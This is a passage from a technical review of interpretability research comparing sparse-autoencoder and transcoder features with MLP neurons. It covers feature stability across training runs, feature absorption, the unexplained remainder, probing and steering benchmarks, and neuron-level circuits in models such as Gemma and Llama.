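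Only 42% of the features met this standard, and 30% did in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Adding more training runs raised the share of matched features only slowly. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 at recognising passages that activate it. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responds to something unrelated. On average, features that recurred in more dictionaries had higher scores, but a feature with a clear page might still not appear in a second run.

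The 42% and 30% figures are for TopK autoencoders, the type OpenAI used for GPT-4. Autoencoders with a ReLU and the older sparsity penalty agreed more often, and earlier studies of small dictionaries of this kind for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features recurred. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so dictionaries of the sizes that browsers now display are among the less stable. Comparisons within Gemma Scope may make features look more stable than they are, because Google DeepMind started all its autoencoders from the same random seed.

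An unmatched feature may still be real. If a model represents more concepts than a dictionary can hold, two runs could each find a different selection of them. Paulo and Belrose draw the more modest conclusion that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up a layer's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. A missing page in a feature browser is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

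### Clear pages for a network that has learned nothing

A more basic check is to train dictionaries on a network with random weights. Features from such a network can't reflect anything learned about language. In Anthropic's 2023 control with shuffled weights, many features fired on a single token, which made them easy to explain.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the check to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activate the feature.

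The random versions scored lower than the trained one in the smallest model, but similarly in the largest. The researchers also ran a trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's usual input vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. This version scored close to chance.

A network with random weights still turns the same word into a similar list of numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn one feature for "stop" and another for "Monday", and both will have simple, accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in all layers.

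The two studies therefore agree on what a random network's features look like. Heap and colleagues add that in larger models an average explanation score may not distinguish them from a trained network's features. They accept that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and their result isn't evidence that these models' features are artefacts. But the explanation score on a feature's page can't establish by itself that the feature reflects learned computation. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures and to sentences in several languages, a test that a feature tied to one token would fail.

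### Why the "starts with S" feature ignores "short"

A feature's label can fit every example on its page and still misdescribe the feature. Chanin and colleagues showed this with an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D", and looked at the features active on the word being asked about, in this case "dog".

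In layer 3, feature 6510 appears to respond to tokens that start with "S", and it detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, fires instead. The model still encodes the fact that "short" begins with "S".

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a layer has two perpendicular directions, (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word "short". The word "sand" has the activations (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1) because it also starts with "S". One possible dictionary has a feature for each direction. Another replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71), which combines both concepts.

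| Word | Dictionary | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sand | separate | 1 | 0 | λ |
| sand | absorbing | 1 | 0 | λ |
| short | separate | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| short | absorbing | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, but the absorbing one has the lower penalty. Encoder weights of (1, −1) are enough to keep its S feature inactive on "short", since they give a sum of 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". The feature's direction is still (1, 0), so its list of output tokens would also look right.

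Absorption works here because "short" never occurs without its first letter. If the two concepts were independent, the combined direction would be wrong whenever the more specific one appeared alone. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial dataset of four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only with another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general one.

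They also tested whether feature 1085 supplies the first letter. On "short", ablating it reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of its direction that lies along "starts with S". That part is about a fifth as large as in feature 6510, but feature 1085 is about five times as active, so it contributes roughly the same amount. A reader of its page would see a feature for the word "short" and have no reason to suspect that it also supplies its first letter.

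Feature 6510's page contains only text on which the feature fires, so a reader could look through a thousand words beginning with "S" without noticing that "short" was missing. Sampling from the whole activation range doesn't help, since every sample still has an activation above zero. These examples can show how specific a feature is but not how sensitive it is. Typing "short" into Neuronpedia's test box would show that the feature doesn't fire on it, but the reader would first have to think of that word.

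Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. First-letter features in sparser dictionaries tended to be specific but miss many words, while those in denser dictionaries tended to catch more words but be less specific. None matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's labelled activations.

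The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which one feature clearly takes over and the general feature does not activate at all. It also stops at layer 17 of 26, after which the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token's position. First letters may be an extreme case, since every word has exactly one and the dictionary can learn a separate feature for any common word. But many concepts form hierarchies, and a missed case matters more if someone uses a feature to look for bias or deception.

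Another problem with labels is that average explanation scores give every feature the same weight, however often it fires, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in a March 2025 post. A dictionary might have 90 clear features that each fire on one token in 1,000, and 10 obscure ones that each fire on one token in 10. Ninety per cent of its feature pages would make sense, but the obscure features would account for over 90% of those active on an average token. This is one reason opening random pages can give a more favourable impression of a dictionary than typing a sentence into Neuronpedia and reading the pages of the features that fire.

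### Matryoshka dictionaries

One proposed fix for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It keeps its features in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activations several times, first from a small group at the start of the list and then from larger and larger groups. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), for example, uses a dictionary of 50 features that has to reconstruct the activations from the first 5, the first 10 and so on up to all 50.

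The two-direction example shows why this helps. Suppose the first group contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. For the word "short", with activations (1, 1), the first group has a squared error of 2 if the S feature doesn't fire. If it fires at 1, the group reconstructs (1, 0) and the error falls to 1. Not firing still reduces the penalty by 0.59λ, but when λ is small, that no longer makes up for the larger error.

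*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared standard and Matryoshka autoencoders on artificial data with a known hierarchy. In the standard autoencoder, a general feature did not activate whenever one of its more specific features was active, a problem known as absorption. The Matryoshka version recovered the true features. Smith and colleagues, who were otherwise pessimistic about sparse autoencoders, thought the design had made substantial progress on both absorption and the combining of separate concepts.

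The design still requires someone to choose the group sizes, and a general concept benefits only if its feature is in an earlier group than the features for specific concepts. It is also not meant to make dictionaries from different training runs agree.

### The part that no feature explains

A browser also omits whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which in Claude 3 Sonnet was up to 35% of the variance. If this remainder consists of concepts too rare for the dictionary, a larger dictionary should eventually cover them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated whether larger dictionaries do so, using dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

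For each token, they subtracted the dictionary's reconstruction from the real activations, then tried to predict the resulting error from the activations with a linear function. Features missing from the dictionary would make this error predictable. For example, if a token has a strength of 3 along a direction that the dictionary covers and 2 along one that it lacks, the error is 2 along the missing direction, and a linear function can compute that error from the activations.

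Linear functions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries capture features that smaller ones miss. The unpredictable part stayed about the same across dictionaries of very different sizes. If that trend continues, even an enormous dictionary would leave some of the activations unexplained.

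The two parts also seem to differ in kind. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well and produced features that were harder to interpret. Both parts still affected the model, each accounting for a share of the increase in prediction loss roughly proportional to its size. Using reconstructions from earlier layers reduced the unpredictable part somewhat, but searching for a better combination of existing features barely helped.

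Large dictionaries also performed poorly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Switching to a larger dictionary may therefore not help much when someone can't make sense of the active features on a difficult passage.

### Features against simple probes

Researchers could accept all these faults if features let them do something they otherwise couldn't. Detecting a concept is a natural test. OpenAI had compared features with single coordinates of the residual stream, but anyone with labelled examples can train a linear probe that uses all the coordinates.

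In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they trained some probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations and others on the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the two answers. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

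In one experiment, researchers picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then used it on new data. They compared the results with and without feature probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, feature probes did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them made the final results slightly worse.

This was not surprising, because a linear probe can find almost any useful direction given enough examples. Features should help most when data is poor, because they limit the probe to meaningful concepts. The researchers therefore reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half of the examples. Features did not consistently improve results in any of these conditions.

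Probes on dictionary features also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a probe was trained to recognise the phrase "living room" in English and tested on another language. One of its eight features was labelled "mentions of living rooms", but another concerned materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024, but the same step made the probe worse on a different task.

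Some of the researchers had been more optimistic a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative" and warns that lower reconstruction error may not make a dictionary more useful. Features helped find mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in the datasets, but simpler methods found similar problems.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

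Smith and colleagues chose a task of practical importance, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safety training). They tested the probes on prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit the training data but were clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

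A linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction also did worse than one on the real activations. Both probes could use any direction, so the difference must come from information that the dictionary lost and left in the unexplained remainder. Some of what the model represents about harmful intent was therefore not available from any combination of feature pages.

After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still saw some use for them. Feature probes had quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets. The team corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe could not rely on it either.

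Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test was weak evidence about the quality of the features. Even a dictionary that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts does not necessarily generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the labels and decide which features a probe may use. He and others had earlier done this with a classifier that judged people's professions partly by gender, removing the gender-related features without needing data that isolated gender. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which made the example less impressive.

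Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A feature could then match the model's concept and still perform worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. A better test of such a feature would be whether it predicts when the model will refuse a request.

Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, replied that he had changed his mind because of many results rather than this one experiment, including absorption, missing features and failures on other tasks. He would have accepted features slightly worse than a probe, but thought such a large gap meant the dictionary had not found the right concept. Marks agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should be disappointed, though his own hopes had never depended on one.

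### Steering and its baselines

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared features with other ways of detecting a concept and of making a model write about it. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia. To test steering, they had a language model give each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero gives 0.

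The main alternatives were a prompt asking for the concept, LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights), and difference in means (the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it). The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
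| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two bottom rows separate the quality of the labels from the quality of the features. When Wu and colleagues ignored the features' labels and instead used labelled texts to find the feature that best detected each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the poor detection therefore came from the labels, which the researchers say often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. But choosing features this way did not improve steering.

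*AxBench* calculated each difference in means from 144 examples, while Anthropic's earlier comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, which favoured features, used at most four.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Some features mainly detect things in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. For instance, one feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to "primary". Steering with it either does nothing or, at high strength, makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Steering with a feature in layer 22 that promotes words for hair produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

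To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues strengthen a feature once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check whether the tokens on its output list become more likely. When they kept only features that passed a strict version of this test, the *AxBench* score in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546. LoRA had scored 0.602 and prompting 1.075, but those scores cover all the concepts, while the filter discards many of them. The result shows that some features steer well, but the filter provides no way to steer toward a concept whose feature fails the test.

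Later work has looked for other signs of a useful feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it, and that adding split features with similar directions can improve steering. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the crowding of other features around a feature's direction partly predicts how strongly one has to steer with it, but in Qwen3-8B it predicted only whether steering would work at all.

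Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". If a feature fired often in posts with a certain tag and rarely in others, the tag became its label. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a mild version of the output test. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but less well than a prompt.

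Better labels were only part of the reason. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the method had found unusually good features. Dropping the output test made little difference, which suggests that a carefully matched input label can predict a feature's effects after all.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't expect steering with features to replace prompts, since developers train models to follow prompts, whereas steering is a kind of controlled damage. They think steering is mainly useful in research, for checking labels. A label based on one dataset may reflect only its quirks, as happened with BERT. But if strengthening a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that supports the label regardless of which texts someone chose to display.

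## The renewed case for neurons, 2024 to 2026

While other researchers were testing dictionary features, the research lab Transluce went back to neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released machine-written descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They argued that good neuron descriptions help people investigate a model without first training a dictionary.

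Their procedure follows OpenAI's explain, predict and score method from 2023, with four changes:

- The explaining model reads ordinary text in which brackets mark the strongly activating tokens. OpenAI had put a number after every token.
- It writes 25 descriptions for each neuron, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score.
- The simulator is a small Llama model that the team fine-tuned to predict activations.
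- The explaining model is a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on good examples. To get these, the team had the original GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and kept the best.

Writing many descriptions helped the most. For one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions scored from 0.01 to 0.86. The worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". With only one attempt, this neuron would probably have got a useless label, even though its pattern is simple. Some of the low scores in OpenAI's project may have had the same cause.

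The team compared the machine descriptions with human ones on 100 random neurons. One of the researchers, who had scored best among four candidates, wrote the human descriptions and could revise them after seeing the simulator's score. The machine descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. Because the simulator had been trained on similar machine descriptions, the team repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 for the machine descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones.

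The figure of 0.61 is hard to compare with OpenAI's average of 0.15 because the model, texts and simulator were different, and 20 of the 25 excerpts behind each of Transluce's scores came from the neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's whole activation range. They found neurons labelled as biblical that were also active on text unrelated to the Bible.

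The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. That price covers two descriptions for each neuron, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones.

### Why a gated neuron needs two descriptions

A neuron in GPT-2 computes one weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. Llama, Gemma and most other recent open models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. One gives a gate value *g* and the other an input value *u*. In Llama the neuron's activation is

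Swish(*g*) × *u*, where Swish(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

Swish is a smooth variant of the ReLU. It is close to *g* for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones, but dips slightly below zero in between. A gated neuron can therefore have a strong activation of either sign.

| Gate value | Input value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
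| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

In the first row the neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream, and in the second it subtracts the same direction. Different text can trigger each case. One of Transluce's neurons has its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra", and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. A page that showed only the highest activations would omit the Pacific Northwest examples.

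In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski explain why each sign of a neuron's activation behaves like a separate unit. When the gate value *g* is large, the activation is roughly *g* × *u*. The best input direction for making both factors large and positive is the sum of the gate weights and the input weights, because the input has to align with both. The best direction for making *u* strongly negative while *g* stays positive is the gate weights minus the input weights. These two directions were nearly perpendicular in the models they examined. Each neuron therefore responds to two largely unrelated input patterns, with opposite effects on the residual stream. They count each neuron as two units in all their comparisons.

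Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built *GLUScope*, a browser that divides the activations further, into the four combinations of gate and input signs. For each combination, each page gives the frequency and the 16 strongest examples from a sample of about 20 million tokens.

Their main example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. The neuron's output direction closely matches the token "again". When its gate and input are both positive, its activation reaches 3.48, but the researchers found no pattern in the examples. When the gate is positive and the input negative, which accounts for 68% of cases, the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The pattern is clearest when both are negative. The next token is then often "again", as after "once", and the neuron makes "again" more likely.

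These activations are positive but never exceed 1.58, so a list of the highest activations would contain only the examples without a pattern. Separating positive from negative activations wouldn't help either, since both of these combinations give positive values. Gerstner and Schütze put only a few selected neurons online, which leaves open how many others have a readable pattern hidden in this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons of the models they studied, so two units per neuron may usually be enough.

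### Circuits made of neurons

A description of one neuron doesn't show whether the neuron matters to a particular answer. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. Most recent work on circuits used dictionary features because researchers assumed that a circuit of neurons would be too large.

Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, two of whom had led *AxBench*, tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used a standard set of sentences that test subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do".

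To test a circuit, the researchers fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Suppose the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 when all units are fixed at their averages, and 3.8 when only the circuit's units vary freely. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also fixed only the circuit's units, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete.

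Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and a circuit of dictionary features needed about as many units.

They first moved the measurement to just before the MLP layer's second matrix, the down projection, where the coordinates are the neurons themselves. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, after the down projection. The coordinates of that output have no nonlinear function of their own, so there is little reason for concepts to line up with them. Some of the evidence against neurons had therefore come from coordinates that were not neurons in this sense, as in the BERT study.

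Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, compares a sentence with a near copy in which a singular subject becomes plural or vice versa. It moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the gradient along the way. This is slow and, in deep models, noisy. They instead used a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for a given sentence. In Swish(*g*), for instance, it holds the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)) constant. The rest of the calculation is then much closer to linear, so one gradient is enough. If a neuron's activation is 5 on one sentence and 1 on the other, and the gradient is 0.2, its score is (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8. RelP only ranks the units, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

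Verb agreement is a narrow task, so the researchers also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. Using Transluce's descriptions, the researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Suppressing any of the other groups except "state" also changed the top answer.

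By scaling the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron's description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where altering a single neuron was enough to change the model's answers, though their tests copied activations between prompts and chose the neurons differently.

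The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons for their readable account of the Dallas question because those neurons' descriptions made sense. Someone using a browser would have to read 257 pages to cover the whole circuit. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

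A language model can do some of this reading. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons behind the distress that Gemma 3 27B expresses when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They gave Claude Haiku each candidate neuron's top examples and output tokens, roughly what a browser page contains, and it picked out 41 neurons as relevant. When the researchers multiplied these neurons' output weights by −4, the share of conversations with high distress fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness did not change.

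Neurons had also done well on tests that don't involve circuits. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats neurons like dictionary features by setting activations below a threshold to zero, which leaves each neuron inactive on most tokens. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, thresholded neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. The threshold removes the weak activations, for which a neuron's examples tend to be most mixed.

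### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder uses its features to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Many of the dictionaries used in recent attribution graphs are transcoders, because they describe what a layer computes as well as what it contains.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder comes closer to a layer's real units. They trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active on a token. They then trained both methods on one of these layers and looked for each neuron's output direction among the directions each method had learned. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

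Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has weights that read from the layer's input and a direction that it adds to the output, so one can check whether a feature is simply a copy of a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call it a neuron feature if its reading weights and output direction both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. They looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows some results at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the first or second half of each model's layers.

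| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

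In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, only about one feature in 14 is a neuron feature, but they make up more than half of the features active on an average token because they fire over ten times as often as the others. Someone using a feature browser would therefore rarely see one when opening pages at random, but would see them constantly when typing in a sentence and opening the pages of its active features.

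According to the study's summary, the share in late layers is over 50%. At the 0.7 threshold, the share exceeds 50% for 7 of the 13 transcoders and ranges from 14% to 48% for the other six. At the looser 0.6 threshold, measured at a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model, the shares range from 38% to 83%. A fair reading is that the share is around half, with large differences between models.

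A neuron feature is usually more selective than the neuron it copies. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, mostly when the neuron is strongly active. The feature's page would therefore look much like the top part of the neuron's page.

### Which features return in a second training run

Paulo and Belrose had found that fewer than half of the features in a TopK dictionary reappear when researchers retrain it from different starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Their smallest dictionary had about 32,000 features, including 8,100 neuron features. Of these neuron features, 7,600 (94%) also appeared in the second run, compared with roughly 9% of the other features. In a dictionary of a million features, 91% of the neuron features reappeared, compared with about 1% of the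 others.

The largest dictionary had only 22,000 recurring features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units when each sign counts separately, so adding hundreds of thousands of features had barely raised the number of stable units above what the layer already had.

These figures come from TopK transcoders. With the JumpReLU function, which Gemma Scope uses, a transcoder of 262,144 features had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features. At least four-fifths of its recurring features were therefore not copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these other features are. Their broader claim, that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer, fits their TopK results much better than their JumpReLU result.

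They suspect that many of the remaining features depend heavily on chance. In the TopK dictionaries, the reading weights of these features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, so training had often only partly changed their direction. The weights of neuron features had almost no similarity left to their starting values. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that were still active had moved far from their starting values, whether or not they copied a neuron.

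A test on addition gives mixed evidence on whether features that match no neuron closely matter. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting these to zero reduces the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely resemble neurons and 24 resemble them only loosely. Removing just the 24 had no noticeable effect, and the two researchers regard them as leftovers from incomplete training. But removing just the 63 left accuracy at 75%, and removing all 87 lowered it to 31%. The loosely matching features seem to matter once the others are gone, so it is too early to dismiss them.

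### Good reconstructions and good predictions

Researchers train most dictionaries to reconstruct activations, and judge them partly by how accurately they do so. But a reconstruction error affects the model's answer only if later layers use the part that is wrong. Suppose a layer's output is (3, 1) and later layers read only the first number. Approximating the output as (3, 0) gives a squared error of 1 and doesn't affect the prediction, while (2.5, 1) gives a squared error of only 0.25 but can change it.

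Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and compared the result with transcoders that used a similar number of features. They measured reconstruction error as the share of variance in the layer's output left unexplained. They measured the effect on predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities match the original model's and grows as they move apart.

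Without adjustment, the neurons did badly on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction error was larger than the variance. The researchers then trained one linear map to correct the combined output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to its original ones than with the transcoders, although the reconstruction was still worse. Further additions improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. The same pattern appeared in several models, and the researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

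The comparison somewhat favors the neurons. The linear map was trained directly for low KL divergence, while most of the transcoders were ready-made and had been trained on reconstruction. A comparison with transcoders given the same extra training would be fairer.

In another test, which needed no such correction, the researchers calculated how each coordinate of the MLP layer's output responds to a small change in each coordinate of its input, and did the same for the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the MLP layer's responses, the transcoder in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored just as high, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. The test covers only very small changes, so the other features might still matter when someone changes an activation by a large amount, as in steering.

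In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the model's output than neurons did, but the TopK transcoders did not.

### Lower activations, word pairs and early layers

Neurons look most interpretable in their top-activating examples. To compare neurons with transcoder features, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a further excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the highest activations, neurons did about as well as features. When the excerpts came from ten equal groups spread over the activation range, both did worse, and neurons declined noticeably more. The warning about top examples that came with Neuroscope and SoLU therefore still applies.

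Features most clearly outperform neurons on word pairs such as "social security". The researchers took 1,500 common pairs and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single unit that best detected each one. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and 0.0% for neurons. Someone looking for a page about "social security" would probably find one among the features, but almost certainly not among the neurons.

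The neurons still contain the information. In each of the six layers, the best single neurons separated a pair from similar phrases with an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, and groups of eight reached at least 0.98, close to the features' scores. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" in the Pythia models.

The figure of 75.6% also depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, features from a Matryoshka transcoder matched the pair in 21.7% of cases, while neurons did so in 0.6%. An ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model detected the pairs equally well, but its features matched them in only 2.6% of cases.

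A high detection score is weak evidence about a unit's page. In all eight models tested, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best single transcoder feature on the 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected. The neurons' averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, and the features' from 0.76 to 0.85. These neurons may be useful detectors, but their strongest activations could still be about something else, as they were for the word pairs.

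Most of the evidence in favor of neurons comes from the later layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 38% of the units in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested, but at most 33% in the first third. The early share was even lower among the most influential units. The researchers suggest that early neurons are more polysemantic and therefore poor targets for a transcoder to copy.

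Even in a later layer, a simple concept may have no neuron of its own. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One fires on "red" but also on "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder had features that fired only on "red". The direction of one of these features was about 0.68 of the first neuron plus 0.38 of the second, with small amounts of two others. This is a real-model example of what happened with citations in the two-neuron layer. The graph from the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer contained only copies of the three mixed neurons.

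Shabalin and Piotrowski take the example as preliminary evidence that a transcoder can separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. They are unsure whether the model itself uses these cleaner features.

### Pages for groups of neurons

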